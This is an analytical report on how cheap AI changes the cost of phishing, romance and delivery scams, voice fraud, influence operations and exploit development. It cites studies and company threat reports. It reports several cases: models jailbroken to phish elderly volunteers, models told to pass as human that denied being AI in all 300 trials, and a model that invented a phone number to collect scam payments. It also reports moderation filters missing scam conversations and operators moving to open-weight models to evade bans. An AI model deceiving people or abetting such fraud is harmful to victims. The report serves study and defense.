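The cost of a message has kept falling. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh generated about 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people, at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. They found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough. They sent none of the emails, but asked 70 people to rate how suspicious samples seemed, from 1 to 5. The AI emails scored 2.75, real phishing emails 4.44, and genuine office emails about 3. The raters were not the people the emails described, so they could not notice mistakes about those people.

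Most participants in these studies were of working age. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested 108 older volunteers in California with emails written by several commercial and open-weight models. They sent 268 emails, and 12 people (11 percent) clicked on at least one. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's model succeeded and none of the 33 from OpenAI's did, but with so few clicks the difference may be chance. No group received human-written emails, so the study cannot show whether AI made older people any easier to fool.

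### What it costs to deliver a message

AI-written emails still have to get past spam filters, which check the sender as well as the text and start to block a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) when it sends too many emails. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a new domain costs about $1 and can send about 100 emails before filters start to block it, which adds one cent to each email. They also sent their emails in batches of ten to avoid the filters.

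In 2024 the domain cost a quarter as much as the model. At the prices Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues report, it costs two and a half to five times as much. The domain's cost per email is still small next to the $1.72 that a tailored email might bring in. Heiding and Lermen suggest requiring domain buyers to prove their identity. If that raised the price of a domain to $10, the attacker would pay ten cents per email for it and keep most of the profit.

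Some filters look for text that people have already reported as spam, which is why email programs kept blocking the control email in the 2024 experiment. Such filters are much less useful when every recipient gets a different text. Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 of their emails against the university's commercial filter, which flagged one. However, their system reused the same few invented senders, and they note that a filter could have caught the emails by those names. An attacker can reword an email for a fraction of a cent, but needs new domains or hijacked accounts to change senders.

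Filters can also use language models to read emails. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. In a smaller test, five models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. Claude caught every phishing email written by human experts but only 81 percent of everyday phishing emails from public databases.

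Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten, which no office would accept, would still have a 15 percent chance of getting all 18 right. In the 2026 version, Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 emails at $3 to $9, or less than a cent each. That is cheap compared with the losses screening could prevent, but defenders have to pay it for legitimate emails too.

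### Why bulk spam gains less

A bulk spammer pays for the writing only once. If the text takes an hour at $34.55 and goes to ten million people, the writing costs $0.0000035 per person, and AI cannot save more than that. For tailored emails, AI cuts the cost of research and writing from about $19 to four cents or less for each target.

Tailoring is still too expensive for spam sent to everyone. Even before the cost of a domain, the cheapest AI emails cost 100 times the $0.00002 that Herley's mass attacker could afford to spend personalizing each message. With the domain, a tailored email costs about 1.2 cents. If a victim pays $100, the attacker needs one victim in about 8,300 recipients to break even, while the spam campaign Herley described made one sale per 12.5 million messages. Cheap AI therefore makes tailored phishing worthwhile against far more people than before, but only in groups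 with a much larger share of viable targets than ordinary spam reaches.

### How much real spam AI writes

*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study of malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025 by Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They trained software to recognize AI-written text and checked how often it was wrong using emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025, AI was writing 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of business email compromise attacks, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

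Criminals were thus using AI most where it saves them least per message, but they had other reasons to use it. The AI emails contained fewer mistakes, and many were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that spammers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted clicks. According to Columbia Engineering, the lead author said attackers were mainly improving their emails "rather than altering attack strategies."

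The figure for business email compromise may be low because a fraudster who hopes for a large bank transfer can justify spending half an hour on an email, with or without AI. Cheap tailoring should matter most for mid-value targets, who were never worth half an hour of a criminal's time, and the two percentages do not measure how many tailored emails these people receive. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, expects business fraud to change more when criminals adopt cheap voice cloning, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

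Reports of online fraud have increased, but nobody has shown how much of the increase comes from AI. Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT was available only for the last 13 months of that period. Hazell cites the security company Darktrace, which saw a 135 percent rise in new kinds of deceptive attack on its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed it to chatbots. One month of data from one company is weak evidence that chatbots caused the rise.

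Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. The 147,000 victims lost an average of about $33,000 each, compared with the $136 per victim that Heiding and colleagues assumed, so much of the money probably went to longer and more elaborate frauds than a single phishing email. Francia and colleagues also point out that researchers can't use the reports to tell whether phishing is becoming more targeted, because the reports count different things, such as complaints in one and confirmed break-ins in another.

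## Can fraud that depends on long conversations be automated?

The phishing experiments ended when the target clicked a link, but many of the most expensive frauds take weeks of conversation. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts somebody by text message and then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labor.

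For Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, researchers interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds where these groups work, along with five victims. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors who had done the chatting, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leader or money launderer. The researchers divide the scam into three stages:

- **Hook.** Workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people through dating and social media profiles, using purchased identities that cost $70 to $100. They ask about the person's job, family and investments, and the team drops anyone who seems poor or suspicious.
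- **Line.** For weeks or months, a worker sends the victim daily messages in the role of an attractive, self-made person. The worker follows a script and keeps dozens of these conversations going at once.
- **Sinker.** A senior specialist takes over and brings the victim to a fake investment website. The victim sees profits and can often withdraw a little money at first. The specialist then presses for larger sums, and invents fees when the victim tries to get the money out.

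The website is a small fixed cost, since one worker had heard that a copy sells for a little over $200. Nearly all the other costs grow with the number of victims.

### A limit of about 7.7 times

Gressel and colleagues found that in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13 percent handled the last stage, as well as management, money laundering and technical systems.

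If a model did all the chatting, about 261 of the 300 people would have nothing to do. The other 39 would handle as many victims as the whole division did before, so victims per worker would rise by a factor of 300/39, or about 7.7. If the gang retrained everybody for the last stage, it could handle at most 7.7 times as many victims. In general, if a share s of the staff has to grow in proportion to the number of victims, automating everyone else's work raises victims per worker by at most 1/s.

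Partial automation achieves much less. If a model let each chat worker handle five times as many conversations, victims per worker would rise by a factor of 1/(0.13 + 0.87/5), or about 3.3.

The limit of 7.7 is based on a headcount from a single division, and it assumes that all of the 13 percent of staff must grow in number with the victims. Some of those staff manage the company or maintain its software, which is closer to a fixed cost. If only half of them had to grow in number, the limit for a large gang would be about 15.

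The saving in money could also be smaller than the saving in staff. Suppose a specialist costs the gang five times as much as a trafficked chat worker. For every 100 staff, the 87 chat workers then cost 87 units and the 13 specialists cost 65. Replacing all the chat workers at no cost would cut the cost per victim by a factor of only 2.3.

Once chatting is cheap, the specialists' time becomes the scarce resource. A gang could then hold many more conversations and send only the richest victims to the specialists, so automation might increase the amount stolen per victim more than the number of victims.

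### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model can do the work of the second stage, using the simulation with 22 volunteers that WIRED described. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was asked to chat on WhatsApp with two partners, a person and an AI agent, for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

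Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages. Other software broke long replies into short bursts, added typos, delayed answers by a few minutes and kept the agent offline at night. Every day, the agent summarized the previous day's conversation so it could refer back to it. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, it apologized for being forgetful, and participants accepted this.

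On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent did so when the AI asked, and 18 percent when the human asked. Participants also scored the AI higher on trust questionnaires and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One said that talking to it was "almost addictive."

The difference in compliance is about six of the 22 participants. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 65 percent for the AI and from 7 to 39 percent for the human partners. Some of the gap may also come from the AI's better story. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had claimed two days earlier to be helping a friend improve.

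The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal jobs. Workers in scam compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The experiment therefore shows that a model can compete with briefly trained amateurs, but not how it would compare with professionals.

Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. Because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, the study could not test the first stage, when most people stop replying. But the volunteers were probably more used to technology than typical victims, and the agent only has to build enough trust for a specialist to take over. Developers have since released much stronger models.

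### Why the filters missed it

The model's developers might stop such conversations if they noticed them, but moderation filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta failed to identify the scams in one test. Gressel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations covering the first two stages, and ran them through the filters. The filters flagged between 1.6 and 18.8 percent of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason. OpenAI's filter, for example, classified a friendly joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment.

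Meta's filter caught 98 percent of fake tax demands and 76 percent of a common online-shopping scam, both of which contain threats or demands for money. Romance baiting contains neither until the last stage, when a person is likely to be running the conversation. The filters also checked one message at a time, and each message was harmless on its own.

A filter that reads the whole conversation might do better. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o reads a user's chat history and decides which stage of a scam it has reached. Such a filter would have to distinguish scams from the many real relationships that begin online, and a false alarm would be unpleasant for people in those relationships.

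Asking the other person whether they are an AI doesn't help much either. Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five versions of the question, 20 times each. The models, which had been told to pass as human, denied being AI all 300 times.

### Forced labor against the price of a model

Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI, starting in late 2024. All 34 said that workers used ChatGPT every day to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Some gangs were testing systems that let one worker chat with several victims at once. But none of the insiders described a gang that had automated the whole second stage, and they said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

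An invented example shows how a worker could cost less than a model until model prices fall. Suppose a gang spends $600 a month to house, feed and guard a worker who handles 30 conversations, or $20 per conversation. A model that sends 40 replies a day in each conversation, at 2.5 cents per reply, costs $30 per conversation each month, so the worker is cheaper. At half a cent per reply, the model costs $6 and is cheaper. SecurityWeek reported a price fall of about that size over one year, so the insiders' answer may already be out of date.

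More recent models are cheap enough for much smaller frauds. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) studied a scam in which someone advertises free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, told ten models to play the seller and get the buyer to send $70, or $35 now and $35 on delivery. The instructions did not mention a scam. The same model also played the buyer, in four versions ranging from trusting to guarded.

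The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, usually by the third exchange. Running both sides of the conversation cost about 2.5 cents per payment. xAI's Grok refused every time, and Anthropic's Opus usually offered to take payment on delivery instead. But four of the cheapest models, which cost less than half a cent per payment, refused only once in 480 conversations. The guarded buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real person, and some models made it up. Moonshot's Kimi gave that buyer an invented phone number 16 times and was paid each time.

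These buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, so the payment rate is weak evidence of how often real people would pay. But the result does show how little the conversation now costs compared with the rest of the scam. Squire left out the marketplace account, which the platform may delete, and the difficulty of moving the money. If a scammer had to pay $70 to $100 for each identity, as the compounds did, they would need two or three payments of $35 to cover each one.

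### Phone calls and cloned voices

A worker can message dozens of victims at once but can talk to only one by phone, so automating phone calls saves more labor per conversation. In 2025 the FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about fake technical support and fake government officials, two frauds that criminals typically run from call centers. The reported losses exceeded $2.9 billion.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated scam caller that connects a phone service to software that transcribes speech, a GPT-4 model that generates the replies, and a synthetic voice that speaks them. The researchers asked 240 volunteers to play employees of an invented company who had access to sensitive information. The system got that information from 52 percent of them, at a cost of $0.50 to $1.16 per success. It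 succeeded with 77 percent of the people who received no warning about such calls and 33 percent of those who received the strongest warning. The information was fictional, so the volunteers had nothing to lose by giving it away.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent could also do the technical part of a scam. While talking to the victim, the agent had to log in to a real website with the victim's password, ask for the security code and move the money. The researchers played gullible victims themselves, so they did not test persuasion. The agent succeeded in 36 percent of 25 attempts, and often failed because it misheard a password. Emptying a bank account took 26 actions and about three minutes.

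The reported cost of less than 75 cents per successful scam leaves out the failed attempts. If a failed call costs as much as a successful one, the average rises to about $1.80. For bank transfers, which worked once in five attempts, the cost rises from $2.51 to about $12.50. Even that is small compared with what a thief could take from a bank account, though the thief would still need a money mule to keep it.

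Voice cloning is a different technique that imitates a particular person's voice. In what the FBI calls distress scams, a caller sounds like a relative who urgently needs money. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025. Criminals also clone executives' voices to order bank transfers. Fang and colleagues mention a British engineering company that lost $25 million to deepfakes, almost as much as the total losses from AI-related business email fraud reported to the FBI in 2025.

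Voice cloning is useful only if the criminal knows whom the target trusts and has a recording of that person. The software may cost almost nothing per call, but a person or a program has to do this research for each target, as in spear phishing.

### How much of the money involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. For the first time, the FBI also published losses for complaints that contained information related to AI.

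| Type of fraud | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

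The FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realize how much AI was involved. Someone who has spent two months texting a stranger usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. If workers in most compounds use ChatGPT as routinely as the 34 insiders described, AI played some part in far more than 4.3 percent of the losses. But AI may have made no difference in some of the AI-related complaints, such as those about a fake fund that merely claimed to trade with AI.

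A scam that involves AI might have succeeded without it. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses from these scams, that would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in total losses since 2024.

The totals for investment fraud show no obvious effect of cheaper conversation. The average loss should fall if AI made less wealthy victims worth the effort, or rise if gangs used it to find richer ones. The average reported loss rose from about $115,000 in 2023 to $137,000 in 2024, then fell to $118,500 in 2025. Complaints almost doubled over the same period, from 39,570 to 72,984, but AI is only one possible reason.

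Other figures also show that the problem is large, but not how much AI adds to it. AARP, an American organization for older people, reports that the Federal Trade Commission counted $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025. Some victims probably complain to both agencies, so adding this to the FBI's figure would count them twice. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) cites estimates that scams and fraud brought in more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2024, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. That is about 50 times what victims reported to the FBI in 2025, but it is a much rougher number because most victims never report anything.

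### Have scam centers cut their staff?

If models were replacing chat workers, scam centers should need fewer people to steal the same amount of money. There seems to be no public staff count that would show this. Squire cites a 2023 estimate by United Nations investigators that criminals had forced hundreds of thousands of people to work in scam compounds, but that was before most of the compounds' use of AI.

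Reports from 2026 still describe human labor. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam center in Myanmar, where he was told to make each victim fall in love within four days. Courtships in the earlier interviews took weeks or months, so gangs may also be reducing the labor per victim by rushing.

Some scam compounds have emptied. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) describes one in Kandal province that its occupants abandoned in January, while the United States was pressing Cambodia to close the industry down. That pressure is a simpler explanation than automation. Marketplace's *Behind the scenes of an abandoned cyber-scam compound* (2026) reports that fraud operations in the country remain active. The workers may also have moved somewhere less visible, since Amerhauser and Goodwin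 found scam centers in apartments, villas, small offices and prisons.

AI could have had an effect even if the number of workers stayed stable, because a gang could keep all its staff and use AI to handle more victims. The number of victims per worker would be a better test, but only the gangs know it.

Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to speed up automation, because software doesn't need housing. Without its chat workers, the division in Myanmar would shrink from 300 people to about 39, who could work from a few apartments. The gang would be harder to find and would no longer need to recruit and imprison people to write its messages.

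## Does cheap text make influence operations more effective?

An influence operation is an attempt to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political groups and hired firms run most of them. Because a sponsor pays the operators, they don't need to make money from their targets, but they do need an audience. To get one, they write posts and articles, translate them, set up accounts or websites that look independent, promote the material, and replace whatever the platforms remove.

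AI has made writing and translation very cheap, but the cost of writing a post does not depend on how many people read it, and lowering that cost does not by itself bring more readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

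### What a propagandist saves on writing

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when it pays to let a model write social media posts and have a person check them. The model is cheaper than writing by hand if

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Here w is the worker's hourly pay, L is the number of posts the worker can write in an hour, α is how many times faster checking is than writing, IC is the inference cost of one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. The right side is the cost of a handwritten post. The left side is the cost of generating and checking one draft, divided by p because unusable drafts also cost money to generate and check.

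Musser took workers' pay and quotas from reports about Russian operations, and the range for α, how many times faster a worker checks posts than writes them, from studies of programmers. At the midpoints of the ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts, so a handwritten post costs 36.5 cents. The same worker can check 90 drafts an hour, at 6.1 cents each, and generating a draft costs about a cent. If three drafts in four are usable, a usable post costs 7.1/0.75, or 9.4 cents. Ten million posts then cost $0.94 million instead of $3.65 million.

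If only one draft in four is usable, the saving shrinks from $2.7 million to about $0.8 million, and below about one in five, writing by hand is cheaper. Musser averaged over 10,000 random combinations of values instead of using the midpoints, and found a break-even point of about 25 percent usable drafts and a saving of about $3 million at 75 percent.

The worker's pay has little effect on the break-even point, because it raises the cost of both writing and checking, but it has a large effect on the amount saved. If three-quarters of drafts are usable, an operator saves $0.6 million on ten million posts at the lowest reported wage, $1.41 an hour, and $4.8 million at the highest, $9.53. Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's pay. An operator who published every draft unchecked would pay about $100,000 for ten million posts, including the unusable ones.

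These savings are modest for a government. OpenAI found that the Rybar-linked user had also drafted proposals for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. The plans included local agents and large events. At Musser's midpoint cost per post, writing 100,000 posts by hand would cost $36,500, or 6 percent of that budget.

### When the propagandist can switch models

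A company that runs its own model can ban propagandists who use it. Musser assumed that a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get around each ban. If the propagandist's only alternative is writing by hand, the company can wipe out the whole saving from using the model, but it has to catch about one draft in 25 on average to do so.

Open-weight models make bans much less effective. Suppose an open-weight model produces 90 percent as many usable drafts as the company's model. At Musser's midpoint values, switching to it costs the propagandist about $105,000 over ten million posts. Once bans cost more than that, the propagandist switches, and better detection adds no further cost. Musser also calculated that training a model from scratch would pay off only above roughly 410 million posts, because adapting an existing open-weight model is so much cheaper.

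Some operators have behaved as the model predicts. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to OpenAI, the wider operation used Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also seen actors move to open models when its safeguards hindered them.

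Other operators still use commercial models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who used ChatGPT through VPNs, although they could have downloaded Chinese models. Musser had noted that propagandists may prefer a convenient tool to the cheapest one. Bans therefore hurt such operators more than the formula implies.

### From the model to the reader

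Musser's calculation covers only the cost of producing usable text. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), including Musser, examined the rest of the process in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected language models to change who runs influence operations, how they behave and what they publish. Lower costs would bring in more groups and more firms for hire. Operators could try new tactics, such as chatbots that talk to people individually. Their text would also be better written and less repetitive, making it harder to detect.

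The paper also divides the process into four stages where somebody could intervene: building the model, getting access to it, spreading the content, and forming beliefs. Bans apply at the second stage. Cheap text helps an operator at the last two stages only if it also helps them find or persuade readers.

### How much operators produced, and who saw it

AI companies' reports on banned accounts give some idea of both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Like OpenAI, Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category 6. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a more recent Iranian case.

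| Operation | Who ran it | Output | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local news for paying clients | A French advertising agency, with one Claude account | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on about 70 websites | Little engagement (Category 2) | Anthropic |
| Fake news in favor of Bangladesh's former ruling party | One person with 29 Claude accounts | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Videos on several channels, no sign of a wider audience (Category 3) | Anthropic |
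| "Grassroots" tweets in Kenya | One person | Batches of 50 tweets | Almost nobody outside the network (Category 1) | Anthropic |
| Pro-Russian news in the Central African Republic | One Russian speaker, working with a local radio station | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio and local news outlets (Category 4) | Anthropic |
| Articles on the US-Iran conflict | Iranian operators posing as seven journalists | Nearly 100 articles | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Antoniuk |
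| Campaign against Takaichi | Part of an operation with hundreds of staff | Memes, videos and hashtags | At most 108 views for a meme on one site and four for a video | OpenAI |

One person with a model can now produce as much text as a small newsroom, but the amount of text had little to do with audience size. The French agency's 8,913 articles reached fewer people than a radio station's daily scripts. Anthropic likewise found that material reached the most real people when state media distributed it.

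The Iranian operators reached readers by getting editors to publish their articles. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches, so better text did help them find an audience, though they needed only about 100 articles. Their mass-produced social media comments attracted little attention.

The influence operation with the highest rating relied heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) reported that Russian operators had set up a fake research center in Latin America and hired local researchers, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, but also to create fake leaked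 documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age."

These cases are a biased sample. The companies often ban operators before they build an audience, which makes the operations look less effective than they might have been. Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers appear in the reports only by accident, as the Chinese campaign did when someone used a company's model to polish a document.

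*Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, studied a real campaign that used a Russian-linked news site. After the site started using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as its earlier articles. The study did not measure how many people read the articles on the site.

### Writing for chatbots instead of people

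If a chatbot picks up a false story from the web, it may repeat the story to anyone who asks about the subject, and the people behind the story pay nothing to distribute it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, and some researchers suspect the articles were meant for chatbots.

Two audits from 2025 disagree about how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about stories the network had spread, and they repeated them in about a third of their answers. Some of its questions assumed that the story was true or asked for help promoting it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and found false claims in about 5 percent of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8 percent. They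 concluded that chatbots use these sites mainly when reliable sources have written little on the subject. If so, mass-produced text is most useful for spreading obscure claims, and publishing more of it does little where good reporting already exists. Developers have since replaced the chatbots tested in both audits.

### Can AI change people's minds?

AI saves the most labor in one-to-one conversations, and experiments suggest that conversations are also more persuasive than posts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved British participants' political opinions 41 percent more than a single message written by the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

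AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models discussed a real petition with British adults for about seven minutes. In two experiments with 14,779 people, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation about something else. The models mostly mobilized people who already supported the cause. The researchers paid everyone to take part, and they suspect that the main bottleneck outside an experiment is getting people to engage.

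Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

- One group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally.
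- A control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In terms of votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

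One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Even among people who saw the covert arguments, the effect was about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, assuming the arguments had no effect on the other 40 percent. The chatbot raised the subject in passing, at most once per session, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it.

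The comparison favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded to 40 percent of its initial size within a month, as in the British experiment, it would still be about four times as large as the covert effect. The experiment is also a better model of a company that secretly steers its own popular chatbot than of a propagandist with fake accounts, who first has to find people to talk to.

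### Would agents find the audience?

Many researchers think distribution was always the hard part. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with reaching people credibly. Others expect agents to change this. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that large groups of agents could maintain consistent identities for months, join real communities, adapt to responses and create a false impression of consensus, with little human supervision.

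Operators have automated parts of the work of reaching an audience. Anthropic found that a Turkish company's platform for Malaysia managed about a thousand fake X accounts and made each one look established before using it. In another case, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an agent read some 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat with his contacts in his style, which gave the agent an existing audience. Anthropic saw no evidence that either operation had spread beyond its own accounts and outlets.

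The models may not yet have been good enough to make influence operations more effective. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview, reports that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage networks of fake people effectively. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

The disagreement is about how many strangers will talk to an agent. Suppose one in 1,000 agrees to a seven-minute conversation, one in five of those then signs a petition they would not otherwise have signed, and approaching each stranger costs a cent in accounts and messages. Each extra signature then takes five conversations and 5,000 approaches, and the approaches cost $50. The conversations cost $3.19 if people hold them at Musser's midpoint wage and perhaps ten cents if a model does, so using the model cuts the total by only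 about 6 percent.

If agents that had spent months in a community could get one stranger in 50 to talk, 250 approaches would be enough and would cost $2.50. Using a model for the conversations would then cut the total cost from $5.69 to $2.60. The persuasion experiments cannot show which rate is realistic, because their participants had already agreed to talk.

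## What does it cost to find and exploit a software flaw with AI?

An exploit is the clearest example of a fixed cost in online crime, because an attacker who has developed one can use it on every computer that still runs the flawed program. In September 2026, one attacker's AI agents broke into 440 print-management servers in 48 countries. According to *Agents Gone Wild*, by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, the agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. If the exploits had cost $2,000 to develop, they would have cost less than $5 per server.

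Many exploits depend on the exact version or settings of a program, so the attacker may have to adapt them before reusing them. Exploits also lose value as users install the patch, so the attacker has to recover the fixed cost before too many have done so.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

An attacker has to search a program for a flaw, confirm that the flaw is real, and build and test an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents did this work using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners.

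The model first rated each of a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Anthropic then started separate agents on different files, beginning with the most promising. Each agent read the code, guessed what might go wrong and ran the program to check. Most of the flaws the agents reported were errors in handling memory, which a standard tool detects automatically, so false alarms were rare. Another agent read each report and discarded flaws too minor to matter.

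Building the exploit is often harder than finding the flaw. One flaw may let an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as reading a piece of memory, so the agent sometimes had to combine two to four flaws to take control of a computer. It could test the exploit on its own copy of the program.

Specialists used to do all of this by hand. Professional security testers told Anthropic that they would have needed weeks to write some of the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in hours. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. AI therefore reduces the fixed cost and lets people without the skills obtain working exploits.

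### What Mythos Preview's work cost

Anthropic ran its agents about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine over the internet, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so an attacker who wanted that flaw should have expected to pay up to $20,000. If there were 40 findings, they averaged about $500 each.

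Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost roughly $10,000. They revealed several important flaws, one dating from 2010.

A thief would have gained little from either of the two old flaws, because the OpenBSD flaw could only crash a machine and Anthropic thought it would be difficult to build an exploit from the FFmpeg one. These prices therefore cover only finding and confirming the flaws.

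The best evidence on the cost of building an exploit comes from flaws that were already public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe two of these exploits in detail. One cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000, and each took less than a day. Both give full control of a computer to someone who already has an ordinary account on it, so an attacker would first need another way to get access.

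These two prices leave out the flaws the model failed to exploit. If half the attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, each working exploit costs twice as much, or up to $4,000. Sometimes Anthropic's spending produced no working exploit at all. After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not get past the system's other defenses to exploit them.

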